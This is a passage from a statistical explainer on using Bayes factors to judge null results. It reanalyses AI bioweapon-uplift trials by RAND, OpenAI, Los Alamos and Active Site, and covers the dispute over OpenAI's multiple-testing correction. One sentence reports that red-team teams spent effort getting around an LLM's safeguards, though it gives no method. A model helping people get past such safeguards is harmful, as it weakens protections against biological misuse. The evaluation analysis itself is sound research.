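In a small trial, p = 0.76 may support "no effect" little more than p = 0.3 does. If the null is true and the outcome is a continuous score, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally probable, so 0.9 is no more likely than 0.1. A high p-value supports the null only to the extent that it would be rarer if there were an effect, and in a small trial it may not be much rarer. Dienes describes a simulation in which the effect was real and the power was 50%. One run gave p = 0.028, and the next, an exact repeat with a new random sample, gave p = 0.817.

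The p-value is a poor guide to how strongly a null result supports no effect, as two medical trials in *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* show. In a trial of clot removal during treatment for heart attacks, 347 of 5,033 patients died with the procedure and 351 of 5,030 without it (p = 0.90). In a trial that added CT scans to cancer screening, doctors missed 5 of 19 cancers with the scans and 4 of 14 without them (p = 1). The second trial had the higher p-value, but its BF01 was only 2.7, compared with 77.7 for the first. Across all 43 null results, the p-value explained about 8% of the variation in the logarithm of the Bayes factor.

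A two-sided p-value doesn't show which arm did better. In RAND's trial, the result for LLM B had a lower p-value than the result for LLM A (0.25 against 0.87), but it is stronger evidence against uplift because the LLM B teams scored well below the internet teams.

High power does not guarantee strong evidence either. *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* (Dienes and Mclatchie, 2017) shows this with two repeats of psychology experiments. In the first original experiment, people who recalled behaving unethically judged a room to be darker, by the equivalent of 13.3 watts. The repeat had over 90% power to detect that effect and found no significant difference. Those two facts alone would give a Bayes factor (BF01) of at least 9.5 in favour of no effect, but the actual data gave about 1.0, which is no evidence either way. The observed difference was 5.5 watts with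 a t-value of 0.17, implying a standard error of about 32 watts, so the measurements were far too noisy to distinguish 13.3 watts from zero.

The second experiment tested whether reminding Asian American women of their Asian identity improved their maths scores. The replication had only 24% power, so the lack of significance alone favoured no effect by about 1.3 to 1. But the scores differed by 4 percentage points in the opposite direction to the prediction, and BF01 was 3.2. Both Bayes factors used a prior that allowed for effects up to roughly twice the original size.

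Null results in other fields can be much weaker than these medical ones. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Evidence in Support of the Null Hypothesis*, Brydges and Bielak (2019) recalculated 195 non-significant t-tests from psychological research on ageing and found strong evidence for the null in only 7.69% of them.

### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

Whether a result is significant also depends on how many tests the researchers count. OpenAI compared the arms on five measures, for five tasks, in two groups of participants, which makes 50 possible comparisons. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted all 50, the threshold for each fell from 0.05 to 0.001. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction.

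Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected soon afterwards that this correction was inappropriate and made the risk look smaller than it was. In his view, the Bonferroni correction suits "fishing expeditions", in which researchers try many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one stands out. OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, which was whether access to an LLM makes people more accurate. Marcus argued that a single test of total accuracy would have answered it without any correction. He also noted that experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which would happen by chance once in 32 times if each task were a coin toss.

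There is a case for correcting for multiple tests, however. If GPT-4 had no effect on anything and the 50 tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level would be 92%. Accuracy was also one of five measures, and readers may reasonably want protection against a company or a critic choosing the most convenient one afterwards. Marcus highlights a task on which four experts reached the high-score threshold with GPT-4 and one did without it, and he describes success as four times more likely. That comparison is one of ten like it and has a one-sided p-value of 0.17 by Fisher's exact test, so it is the kind of result that corrections are meant to guard against. The coin-toss argument is also too strong, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks, and a few unusually able people in one arm could have raised its scores on every task.

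Marcus is largely right on the central point, though. Total accuracy is a natural summary of the five tasks, and the trial's main purpose was to test whether GPT-4 improved access to accurate information. The same people produced all the scores, so many of the tests overlapped, which makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. Hong and colleagues did not correct the Active Site results for individual tasks because they judged that each task measured a distinct skill and that a correction would be too conservative.

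Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that public criticism focused mainly on the correction. He adds that the same score differences could have been significant in either OpenAI's trial or RAND's if there had been many more participants.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but it also misses more real effects, so a null result is less informative. With 25 people per arm and a large standardised effect of 0.8, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 cuts the power from 87% to about 34%. If we know only that the result was non-significant, the Bayes factor favouring no effect over an effect of that size falls from 7.5 to 1.5.

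OpenAI observed that many statistical methods are designed to minimise false positives, but that in tests of model risk a false negative may be far more harmful, because the test is supposed to act as a tripwire. A company could release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs because of a false negative, whereas a false positive might lead it to add unnecessary ones.

A Bayes factor for total accuracy avoids the argument about significance thresholds because its calculation doesn't use one. The Bayes factor is the same whether the researchers ran one test or 50. The number of comparisons still matters if someone picks out the most striking one, so it helps to choose the outcome before seeing the results.

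### Whether data can support a null hypothesis

Marcus also wrote that "you can't prove a null hypothesis", only reject it. The idea goes back to Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, and it is sound as a warning about significance tests. Even *Statistical significance and its critics*, which defends such tests, calls it a fallacy to treat a non-significant result as evidence for the null.

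Data can support a null without proving it, just as they can support an effect. The clot-removal trial, with its BF01 of 77.7, is a clear example. Equivalence testing, a form of significance testing, can also support a practical version of the null. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter and test whether the data rule out anything larger. Pawel and colleagues recommend both Bayes factors and equivalence tests for null results, and note that showing the absence of an effect usually takes a larger sample than showing its presence.

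Marcus was right that OpenAI had not shown GPT-4 to be harmless, but the reason is that OpenAI's sample was small and accuracy scores were higher in the GPT-4 arm. A larger trial with nearly equal scores could have provided good evidence against meaningful uplift.

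## Computing the Bayes factor when the outcome is a score

When the outcome is a score, such as RAND's plan ratings or OpenAI's accuracy marks, a Bayes factor can be computed in a spreadsheet from just three numbers. The trial provides the estimated difference between the arms (d) and its standard error (s). The analyst chooses the third number, the prior scale (τ, or tau), which sets how large an effect is plausible under the uplift hypothesis.

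### The formula for a normal prior

The method treats the estimate as the true effect plus a chance error, and assumes the error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero with standard deviation s. If the null is true, the true effect is zero, so the estimate follows the same distribution.

If the uplift hypothesis is true, the true effect can take many values. The simplest prior is another bell curve, centred on zero with standard deviation τ. The estimate then has two independent sources of spread, the prior and the chance error. Independent spreads combine by adding their squares, so the estimate follows a wider bell curve with standard deviation √(s² + τ²). The likelihood of each hypothesis is the height of its curve at the observed estimate, and BF01 is the ratio of the two heights:

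BF01 = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−(z²/2) × τ²/(s² + τ²)), where z = d/s

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The square root is the ratio of the two curves' heights at zero, where the null's curve is taller because it is narrower. The exponential reduces that ratio as the estimate moves away from zero, because a narrower curve falls off faster. Pawel and colleagues derive a more general formula for a prior centred on any value.

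If the two arms have the same average, the exponential part equals 1 and only the square root remains. BF01 is then 1.4 if the prior scale equals the standard error, and 3.2 if the prior scale is three times the standard error. So even a tie is weak evidence of no uplift when the standard error is about as large as the effects people worry about.

### The one-sided version

A prior centred on zero gives equal probability to the LLM lowering scores and raising them, but most people use "uplift" to mean an increase. The usual remedy is a half-normal prior, which drops the negative half of the curve and doubles the positive half. Dienes suggests it when a theory predicts the direction and rough size of an effect, with the scale set to that size. With a scale of 1 point, the prior gives a 68% probability that the true uplift is below 1 point and a 95% probability that it is below 2.

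To get the one-sided BF01, divide the two-sided one by:

2Φ(z × τ / √(s² + τ²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, which spreadsheets calculate as NORM.S.DIST(x, TRUE). In this formula, Φ is the probability that the true effect is positive, given the data and the two-sided prior. After a tie, that probability is one half, so the divisor is 1 and BF01 stays the same. A large positive estimate brings the divisor close to 2 and nearly halves BF01. A negative estimate makes the divisor less than 1, which raises BF01.

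### Recovering a standard error

Many reports give a difference and a p-value but no standard error. The p-value determines how many standard errors the estimate is from zero, and dividing the estimate by that number gives the standard error. For a two-sided p-value, the number is the point on the standard normal curve with p/2 of the area to its right, or NORM.S.INV(1 − p/2) in a spreadsheet. For a one-sided p-value, it is NORM.S.INV(1 − p).

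RAND's LLM A teams scored 0.12 points above the internet teams, with a two-sided p-value of 0.87. The corresponding z is 0.164, so the standard error is s = 0.12 / 0.164 ≈ 0.73.

The standard error s can also be calculated from other reported numbers. If a paper gives a t-value, s is d divided by t. If it gives an F-value for a comparison of two groups, Dienes notes that t is the square root of F. If it gives a 95% confidence interval based on the normal distribution, s is the width of the interval divided by 3.92.

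Because RAND printed every team's score, it is possible to check how well these shortcuts work:

| Source of the standard error | LLM A | LLM B |
|---|---|---|
| The teams' scores | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Reported t-value | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| p-value, using a t-distribution | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| p-value, using a bell curve | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The bell curve gives values that are slightly too large because RAND's p-values come from a t-distribution, which has a similar shape but heavier tails. The exact shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which for two groups of four teams are 8 − 2 = 6. In a spreadsheet, T.INV.2T(p, 6) converts a two-sided p-value to a t-value.

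Rounding matters most when the p-value is high, because the estimate and the number it is divided by are then both small. With the bell curve, the rounded figures for LLM A are compatible with any standard error from about 0.68 to 0.79. If the estimate is exactly zero, the method fails because every standard error gives a p-value of 1.

### RAND's plan scores

The calculation for LLM A uses the standard error from the scores, 0.69, and a prior scale of 1 point. On RAND's scoring scale, one point is the difference between a plan with "significant flaws" that needs substantial revision (3) and one with "multiple flaws" that needs additional effort (4). The results below also cover prior scales of 0.5 and 2 points, since how to choose the prior scale is a separate problem.

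- z = 0.12 / 0.69 = 0.17
- Square root: √(1 + 1² / 0.69²) = 1.76
- Exponential: exp(−(0.17² / 2) × 1 / (0.69² + 1)) = 0.99
- Two-sided BF01: 1.76 × 0.99 = 1.74
- Divisor: 2Φ(0.17 × 1 / √(0.69² + 1)) = 2Φ(0.14) = 1.11
- One-sided BF01: 1.74 / 1.11 ≈ 1.6

Someone who thought uplift and no uplift equally likely before the trial would therefore put the probability of no uplift at 61% afterward. With a standard error of 0.69, even an exact tie would have given a Bayes factor of only 1.8.

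The same steps give these one-sided values of BF01 for RAND's three comparisons:

| Comparison with the internet teams | Estimate (SE) | Scale 0.5 | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM A | +0.12 (0.69) | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| LLM B | −0.56 (0.44) | 2.9 | 5.2 | 10 |
| Both models | −0.22 (0.46) | 1.9 | 3.3 | 6.3 |

Someone who had only the p-value for LLM A, and so used 0.73, would get 1.1, 1.5 and 2.6.

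The result for LLM B is much stronger evidence against uplift because its estimate is negative, and the one-sided uplift hypothesis includes only positive effects. The null fits a score of −0.56 better than any positive effect does, though not particularly well. The two-sided BF01 at the same scale is only 1.2, so nearly all of the evidence comes from the direction of the result.

A result in the wrong direction isn't always good evidence for the null. Dienes gives an example in which the theory allows any effect from 0 to 20 points and the estimate is −5. If the standard error is 10, BF01 is 2.3, and if the standard error is 5, it is about 6.

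The Bayes factor of 5.2 for LLM B also doesn't test whether the model made the teams worse. Reversing the half-normal prior, so that it covers only negative effects, gives a BF01 of 0.7, which slightly favours a negative effect over no effect. A negative effect is conceivable, because Mouton and colleagues report that checking the model's answers and getting around its safeguards seemed to slow the teams down, and one team thought LLM B might have slowed its work. However, Mouton and colleagues did not consider the evidence sufficient for a definite explanation.

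Multiplying 1.6 by 5.2 to get a combined Bayes factor of 8 would be wrong, because both comparisons use the same four internet teams. If those teams happened to be unusually good, both models would look worse. The combined comparison counts the internet teams once and gives 3.3 at a scale of 1, but it is useful only if the average of two quite different models is worth knowing.

The viability scores mix biology with operational planning, and someone worried about biological knowledge may care more about the biology ratings. On those, the LLM A teams scored 0.50 points lower than the internet teams (p = 0.68) and the LLM B teams 1.00 point lower (p = 0.22). The standard errors, calculated from the team ratings, are 1.14 and 0.69. At a scale of 1 point, BF01 is 1.7 for LLM A and 3.7 for LLM B. Although the LLM A teams scored lower than the internet teams, their result is very little evidence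 against uplift because the ratings varied so much.

The shape of the prior matters as well as its scale. Dienes also describes a normal prior centred on the expected effect, with a standard deviation half as large, and says it usually gives a similar answer to the half-normal. For an expected effect of 1 point, it gives a Bayes factor of 2.1 for LLM A, close to the half-normal's 1.6. For LLM B it gives 11, about twice the half-normal value, because it puts little probability on small positive effects, which fit a negative estimate better than large ones do.

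### Correcting for very few teams

The formula treats the standard error as known, but RAND's standard errors are estimates from eight scores. If those teams' scores were unusually similar by chance, the calculated standard error is too small. A common correction replaces the bell curve for chance errors with a t-distribution, whose heavier tails allow for this uncertainty. The average over the prior then has no simple formula, but a computer can approximate it by adding up many small slices.

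With 6 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1 point, BF01 stays at 1.6 for LLM A and falls from 5.2 to 4.1 for LLM B. The correction matters more for LLM B because its estimate is further from zero. Heavier tails make it more plausible that a model with a true positive effect would score this low by chance. The correction would be tiny in a trial with 25 people per arm.

Using the t-distribution still assumes that individual scores are roughly bell-shaped. This matters little with many participants, because averages tend towards a bell curve even if individual scores do not. With only four teams per arm, the averages cannot be relied on to follow a bell curve, and four scores are too few to check the assumption.

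### OpenAI's accuracy scores

Among the experts in OpenAI's trial, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4, on a scale from 1 to 10. The article's text gives no standard deviation or p-value for this difference. Marcus criticised the missing p-value and wrote that a competent peer-reviewed journal would not have accepted it.

OpenAI says in a footnote that total accuracy is significant without the correction, which lets us calculate an upper limit on the standard error. The appendix describes the tests as one-sided t-tests. With 25 people per arm there are 48 degrees of freedom, and a one-sided result is significant at the 5% level if t is at least 1.68. The standard error was therefore at most 0.88 / 1.68 = 0.52 points.

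At that limit, a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 point gives a BF01 of 0.38. A smaller standard error would give a lower BF01, so 0.38 is the highest value possible on this reading of the footnote. The highest BF01 is 0.40 with a scale of 0.5 points and 0.56 with a scale of 2. With a scale of 1, the data are therefore at least 2.6 times as probable under uplift as under no uplift, and someone who started at even odds would now put the probability of uplift at 72% or more.

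At the limit, this is weak evidence for uplift, worth only a bare mention on the verbal scales. OpenAI's summary, "at most a mild uplift", describes the result better than "no effect", although the trial could not rule out a larger effect.

The footnote refers to "this difference", but the sentence it is attached to is about "these differences", 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students. It is very unlikely to refer to the students alone, because for a difference of 0.25 to be significant, individual students' average scores would need a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, which is very small for a 10-point scale. The experts' result requires a standard deviation of no more than 1.9, which is plausible.

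OpenAI might instead have meant all 100 participants together. The average difference across the two groups is about 0.57 points, so the same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.5 for everyone combined. The footnote would then set no limit for the experts alone.

The footnote also leaves out the significance threshold. If OpenAI meant a two-sided 5% test, or divided the threshold between the two groups of participants, the experts' t-value must have been at least 2.0 and BF01 at most 0.24. The 0.38 is based on the version of the usual 5% test that is easiest to pass, so it represents the weakest evidence for uplift consistent with the footnote on the experts-only reading.

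There is no limit from which to calculate the students' standard error. If we assume it was also about 0.5, their difference of 0.25 points gives a BF01 of 1.5 at a scale of 1 point. That would be almost no evidence either way, and it would not contradict the result for experts.

OpenAI's accuracy scoring may have added noise. As Walsh explains, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Such scores may not follow a bell curve. OpenAI repeated its tests with the Mann–Whitney U-test, which uses only the ranking of the scores, and reached the same conclusions, but it doesn't report whether this also held for the uncorrected total.

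### The default t-test

Many researchers prefer not to choose a prior scale in points. The Bayesian t-test that the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues popularised in 2009 uses the standardised effect, which is measured in standard deviations. Its prior is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The prior scale is the distance on either side of zero that contains half of the probability, and common software sets it to 0.707 standard deviations.

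The test needs only the t-value and the size of each group. It accounts for uncertainty in the standard deviation, so a small trial needs no further correction. For RAND, it gives a two-sided BF01 of 1.9 for LLM A and 1.2 for LLM B. The evidence for the null looks weaker for LLM B because the default prior also covers negative effects. With a prior that covers only positive effects, the values are 1.7 for LLM A and 3.2 for LLM B.

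How many points the default scale of 0.707 standard deviations represents depends on how much the participants' scores vary. It is 0.69 points on RAND's scale in the LLM A comparison but 0.44 in the LLM B comparison, because those teams' scores varied less. Using the default in both comparisons therefore means testing two different uplift hypotheses about the same task. Dienes argues more generally that a default prior is relevant only if it roughly matches what the theory in question predicts.

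### The BIC shortcut

Faulkenberry (2018), in *Computing Bayes factors to measure evidence from experiments*, gives a formula that works on a pocket calculator. It uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a statistical model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra parameter. For a t-test with n participants in total and df degrees of freedom:

BF01 ≈ √(n × (1 + t²/df)⁻ⁿ)

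For LLM A, with n = 8, df = 6 and t = 0.17, this gives 2.8. For LLM B it gives 1.1.

The formula doesn't require choosing a prior scale, but it roughly corresponds to using a "unit-information" prior, which carries about as much information as a single observation. For a difference between two equal groups, this prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 on the standardised scale. Pawel and colleagues used such a prior in their main analysis of the cancer experiments, and note that wider ones are uncommon because they assume very large effects. For OpenAI's experts, a standard deviation of 2 would correspond to as much as 3.7 points on a 10-point scale. Putting so much probability on large effects weakens the support for the alternative hypothesis when the observed effect is moderate, so the formula tends to favour the null.

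In Faulkenberry's own example, a trial with 73 participants had found that caffeine improved memory (t = 2.0, p = 0.049). Although that result is statistically significant, the shortcut gives a BF01 of 1.16, which is very slight evidence for no benefit.

Faulkenberry also compared the shortcut with the standard software on simulated experiments, and the two favoured the same hypothesis in at least 92.7% of cases. But the software used a similarly wide prior and the smallest simulated experiments had 120 observations, so this agreement offers little reassurance for a trial with eight teams.

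The methods give these results for the same data. The OpenAI figures are upper limits, calculated by assuming that the experts' difference was just significant in a one-sided test.

| Method | RAND, LLM A | RAND, LLM B | OpenAI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal prior, scale 1 point | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.38 |
| The same with a t-distribution | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.39 |
| Default t-test, positive effects only | 1.7 | 3.2 | 0.61 |
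| Default t-test, both directions | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| BIC shortcut | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The LLM A result is weak evidence whichever method is used, but the OpenAI result depends more on the method. At the limit, both two-sided methods slightly favour the null, while the one-sided methods favour uplift. The one-sided values are more relevant because the question was whether GPT-4 helps.

### Free software

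A spreadsheet can handle the normal and half-normal formulas and the BIC shortcut. Dienes's free online calculator handles uniform, normal and half-normal priors from an estimate and its standard error, but the version linked in the 2014 article uses Flash, which modern browsers no longer run. Pawel and colleagues provide code for the normal prior in R, a free statistical programming language.

The R package BayesFactor and the desktop program JASP are free, and both can run the default t-test with the prior restricted to positive effects. Another R package, *baymedr*, works from summary data, uses the same default scale of 0.707, and has a web application for people who don't write code. A few lines of R can do the averaging for the t-distribution correction with a prior in points.

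## Computing the Bayes factor when participants pass or fail

When participants simply pass or fail, the Bayes factor comes straight from the counts. If each of n people in an arm passes with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of exactly y passes is

P(y passes) = C(n, y) × pʸ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ

Here C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y people out of n. The formula is the binomial likelihood for one arm, and multiplying the likelihoods of the two arms gives the likelihood of the whole trial. Both arms have the same p under the null hypothesis and different values of p under the uplift hypothesis.

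### The unknown baseline rate

The invented trial with 10 people per arm used a known baseline rate of 30%. In a real trial, nobody knows this rate. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, call such a number a nuisance parameter, meaning that it is required for the calculation but isn't what researchers want to find out.

A wrong guess at the baseline rate can badly distort the Bayes factor. Active Site's planners expected 18.8% of the internet arm to complete the core workflow. If an analyst took that rate as known, the LLM arm's 4 completions out of 77 would be about 14 million times as probable under no effect as under a doubling of the rate. That ratio is far too high because the task was harder than planned, and only 5 of the 76 participants in the internet arm completed it. Taking the observed 6.6% as exact gives a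 ratio of 13, which is still too high because five successes are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Estimating the baseline from both arms, separately under each hypothesis, gives a ratio of only 2.6.

An analyst can use the data to inform the baseline success rate in two main ways. One is to average the likelihood over a prior for the baseline, which gives a Bayes factor. The other is to set the baseline to the value that makes the data most probable under each hypothesis, which gives a likelihood ratio. Fisher's exact test doesn't need a baseline because it takes the total number of successes as given, which makes the baseline cancel out. Critics have long objected that this throws away information, but Choi and colleagues find that the loss is often close to zero.

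### The formula with uniform priors

The simplest prior is uniform, treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable. The null hypothesis then has one unknown rate shared by both arms, and the alternative has a separate rate for each arm, with independent priors. For now, the alternative includes the possibility that the LLM lowers the success rate.

With a uniform prior, every possible count of successes is equally probable. An arm of n people can have 0 to n successes, so each count has probability 1/(n + 1). With n1 people in one arm and n2 in the other, each pair of counts has probability 1/[(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)] under the alternative. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (Dudbridge, 2023) uses the equal probability of counts for a different purpose.

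Under the null, all N = n1 + n2 people share one rate, so the total number of successes has probability 1/(N + 1). Given that total, chance alone determines how the successes split between the arms. The probability of the observed split is the hypergeometric probability, the same quantity that Fisher's test adds up to get a p-value:

hypergeometric probability = C(n1, y1) × C(n2, y2) / C(N, y1 + y2)

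Dividing the null's probability by the alternative's gives

BF01 = [(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (N + 1)] × hypergeometric probability

Jamil, Ly and colleagues (2016) give an equivalent formula in *Default “Gunel and Dickey” Bayes factors for contingency tables* and credit it partly to Jeffreys. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), Jeffreys began his 1935 paper on significance tests with this problem of two large populations, each sampled for some property.

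The BayesFactor package and JASP both include the test, but the user has to specify how the researchers collected the data. For an uplift trial, the right option is "independent multinomial", which means the researchers fixed the size of each arm in advance. In one simulation by Jamil and colleagues, the same counts gave a Bayes factor of 3.04 in favor of an effect under one option and 9.19 under another.

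### Los Alamos, OpenAI and Active Site

On the first attempt in the Los Alamos pilot, one of five people succeeded with the internet and three of five with ChatGPT o1. There are 210 ways to choose four successful people out of ten, and 5 × 10 = 50 of them take one person from the internet arm and three from the LLM arm. The hypergeometric probability is therefore 50/210 = 0.238. In a spreadsheet, HYPGEOM.DIST(3, 5, 4, 10, FALSE) gives the same number. Then:

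BF01 = (6 × 6 / 11) × 0.238 = 0.78

This BF01 of 0.78 very slightly favours a difference between the arms. After two attempts the counts were three and four, and BF01 is 1.4, which very slightly favours no difference. However, the paper is inconsistent about the internet arm's count after two attempts. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one additional person in that arm succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two, but they give the total as three of five. If the total was two, BF01 is 0.78 again.

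No outcome of this pilot could have been strong evidence for the null. With five people per arm, the highest possible BF01 is 3.3, which requires everyone to pass or everyone to fail. If three people in each arm had passed, BF01 would have been 1.6.

For the OpenAI task on which 1 of 25 experts reached the high-score threshold with the internet and 4 of 25 with GPT-4, the same formula gives a BF01 of 2.0, so under uniform priors the data slightly favour no difference. BF01 is 1.2 for Active Site's cell culture task, where 42 of 76 participants succeeded in one arm and 53 of 77 in the other, and 9.8 for the full workflow.

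### Counting only positive uplift

These values compare the null with a difference in either direction. To restrict the alternative to positive uplift, Jamil and colleagues use the same correction as for scores. They divide BF01 by twice the probability that the LLM arm's true rate is higher, given the data and the uniform priors.

The same spreadsheet function, in its cumulative form, gives this probability when one is added to the size of the LLM arm and to the total number of successes, and two to the total number of people. For the first attempt at Los Alamos, HYPGEOM.DIST(3, 6, 5, 12, TRUE) is 0.88, so the one-sided BF01 is 0.78 / 1.76 = 0.44.

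| Result | Internet arm | LLM arm | BF01, either direction | Probability that LLM rate is higher | BF01, positive uplift only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Los Alamos, two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.4 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI, one task | 1 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| Active Site, cell culture | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
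| Active Site, full workflow | 5 of 76 | 4 of 77 | 9.8 | 0.36 | 13 |

The LLM arm did better in the first four rows, and none of them gives more than negligible evidence for the null once the alternative predicts uplift. The cell culture result and the first attempt at Los Alamos now weakly favour uplift. On the full workflow, the LLM arm did slightly worse, so BF01 rises from 9.8 to 13, which would count as strong evidence for the null on Jeffreys's scale.

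### Why uniform priors favour the null when success is rare

A Bayes factor of 13 is suspiciously large for nine successes, and most of it comes from the prior. Given the internet arm's 5 completions out of 76, the null implies that the LLM arm has the same low rate, and the probability of exactly four completions is 12.5%. Under the alternative with independent uniform priors, the internet arm's result has no bearing on the LLM arm. Four completions then have a probability of 1.3%, the same as every other count from 0 to 77.

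The uniform prior therefore puts 80% of its probability on LLM success rates above 20%, which is more than three times the rate in the internet arm. Few people who worry about uplift expect an effect that large. Because the test mostly compares no effect with enormous effects, the Bayes factor easily favors no effect.

Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021), in *A Puzzle of Proportions*, compared this test with one that instead puts a bell-curve prior on the logarithm of the odds ratio, so that doubling and halving the odds are equally far from no effect. Under this prior, if the success rate in one arm is very low, the rate in the other arm is probably low too. If nobody succeeds in either of two arms of 100 people, the uniform-prior test gives a BF01 of 50.75 and the odds-ratio test gives 1.40. The second result is much more sensible, because a task that nobody completes gives little evidence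 about whether help makes a difference. If half of each arm succeeds, the two tests give 5.70 and 3.67.

The tests can even favour opposite hypotheses. In a large trial of aspirin, 26 of 11,034 people taking a placebo had a fatal heart attack, compared with 10 of 11,037 taking aspirin. The uniform-prior test favours no effect by about 20 to 1, while the odds-ratio test favours an effect by about 5 to 1. Dablander and colleagues recommend the odds-ratio test as the new default for comparing two proportions. They also note that changing the uniform-prior test's settings would not have revealed the problem, because when rates were very low the test strongly favoured the null across the whole range they tried.

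This also affects some of the medical evidence. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* used the uniform-prior test. When Dablander and colleagues applied both tests to 39 of that paper's 43 null results, the median BF01 was 12.3 with uniform priors and 4.8 with the odds-ratio prior. For the clot-removal trial, where about 7% of patients died in each arm, putting the log odds ratio and its standard error into the normal formula for scores, with a prior scale of 1, gives a BF01 of about 13 instead of 77.7. That is still good evidence of no effect, but much weaker than it seemed.

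The table below applies a one-sided version of the same idea to the uplift trials. The prior on the log odds ratio is half-normal with a scale of 1, the default width in the odds-ratio test. It gives a 50% probability that the LLM multiplies the odds of success by less than about 2, and a 95% probability that the multiplier is less than about 7. The calculation treats the total number of successes as fixed, as Fisher's test does, and averages the likelihood over the prior numerically. The test that Dablander and colleagues recommend also has a prior on the average success rate, so it would give somewhat different Bayes factors.

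| Result | BF01, uniform priors | BF01, odds-ratio prior |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, first attempt | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Los Alamos, two attempts | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| OpenAI, one task | 1.1 | 0.49 |
| Active Site, cell culture | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Active Site, full workflow | 13 | 2.2 |

Both columns are for positive uplift only. The workflow result falls from strong evidence to evidence worth no more than a bare mention. The OpenAI result, which also has a very low baseline, goes from neutral to mildly favouring uplift, although it is only one of ten similar comparisons. The Los Alamos values hardly change.

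Dablander and colleagues found that the two kinds of prior led to very similar conclusions about the size of each effect, even where the Bayes factors were far apart. So when a large Bayes factor favors the null but the interval for the effect is wide, the alternative hypothesis may be unrealistic.

### The workflow result against specific effects

The analyst can also avoid an unrealistic prior by testing specific effects, such as the LLM multiplying the rate of completing the workflow by exactly 2, 3 or 5. For each risk ratio, the analyst finds the baseline rate that maximizes the likelihood of the observed counts, then compares that likelihood with the maximum likelihood under no effect, for which the baseline rate is fitted separately.

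| Hypothesis | Best baseline rate | Expected completions, internet arm | Expected completions, LLM arm | Support for no effect over this hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 5.9% | 4.5 | 4.5 | |
| Risk ratio of 2 | 3.9% | 2.9 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Risk ratio of 3 | 2.9% | 2.2 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Risk ratio of 5 | 1.9% | 1.4 | 7.3 | 39 |

The actual counts were five completions in the internet arm and four in the LLM arm. A fivefold effect fits these counts badly even with the most favourable baseline, because five would be surprisingly high for the internet arm and four surprisingly low for the LLM arm. A doubling fits them only a little worse than no effect does. If no effect and a fivefold effect were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the fivefold effect is now about 3%. The same calculation for a doubling gives 28%.

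The values for risk ratios of 2 and 3 are close to the earlier values of 2.4 and 6.1, which took the total of nine as given and used odds ratios of 2 and 3. Odds ratios and risk ratios are nearly the same when success is rare, and the agreement fits the finding by Choi and colleagues that taking the total as given loses little information.

These numbers are likelihood ratios, not Bayes factors averaged over a prior. Each one assumes a single effect size and uses the best-fitting baseline instead of averaging over plausible baselines. Fitting a value to the data makes a hypothesis look somewhat better, but every hypothesis here fits exactly one number, so the advantage roughly cancels. The effect size adds no such advantage because it was chosen without using the result.

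A person who considers several effect sizes possible has to average their likelihoods. If risk ratios of 2, 3 and 5 are equally probable, the Bayes factor is about 5.4 in favour of no effect. The risk ratio of 2 contributes 70% of the average likelihood, because it is the only one of the three that fits the data reasonably well.

### Why rare success leaves so little information

The Active Site trial had 153 participants, but for questions about ratios the number who succeeded matters far more. The standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is approximately

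√(1/y1 − 1/n1 + 1/y2 − 1/n2)

When success is rare, the standard error depends mostly on the number of successes, because the terms with the numbers of participants are tiny. For the workflow, the standard error is 0.65, so chance typically moves the observed risk ratio up or down by a factor of about 1.9. For cell culture, with 95 successes among the same people, it is 0.13, or a factor of 1.14.

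With so few successes, a few participants can change the conclusion. If six people in the LLM arm had completed the workflow instead of four, the Bayes factor for no effect over a doubling would have been 1.4 instead of 2.6. If eight had completed it, the data would have slightly favoured the doubling.

The results cannot rule out small effects. The workflow result favours no effect over a 25% increase in the success rate by a factor of only 1.2. The cell culture result favours a 25% increase over no effect by a factor of 4.5, which is the highest factor for any increase because 25% is the increase the trial observed.

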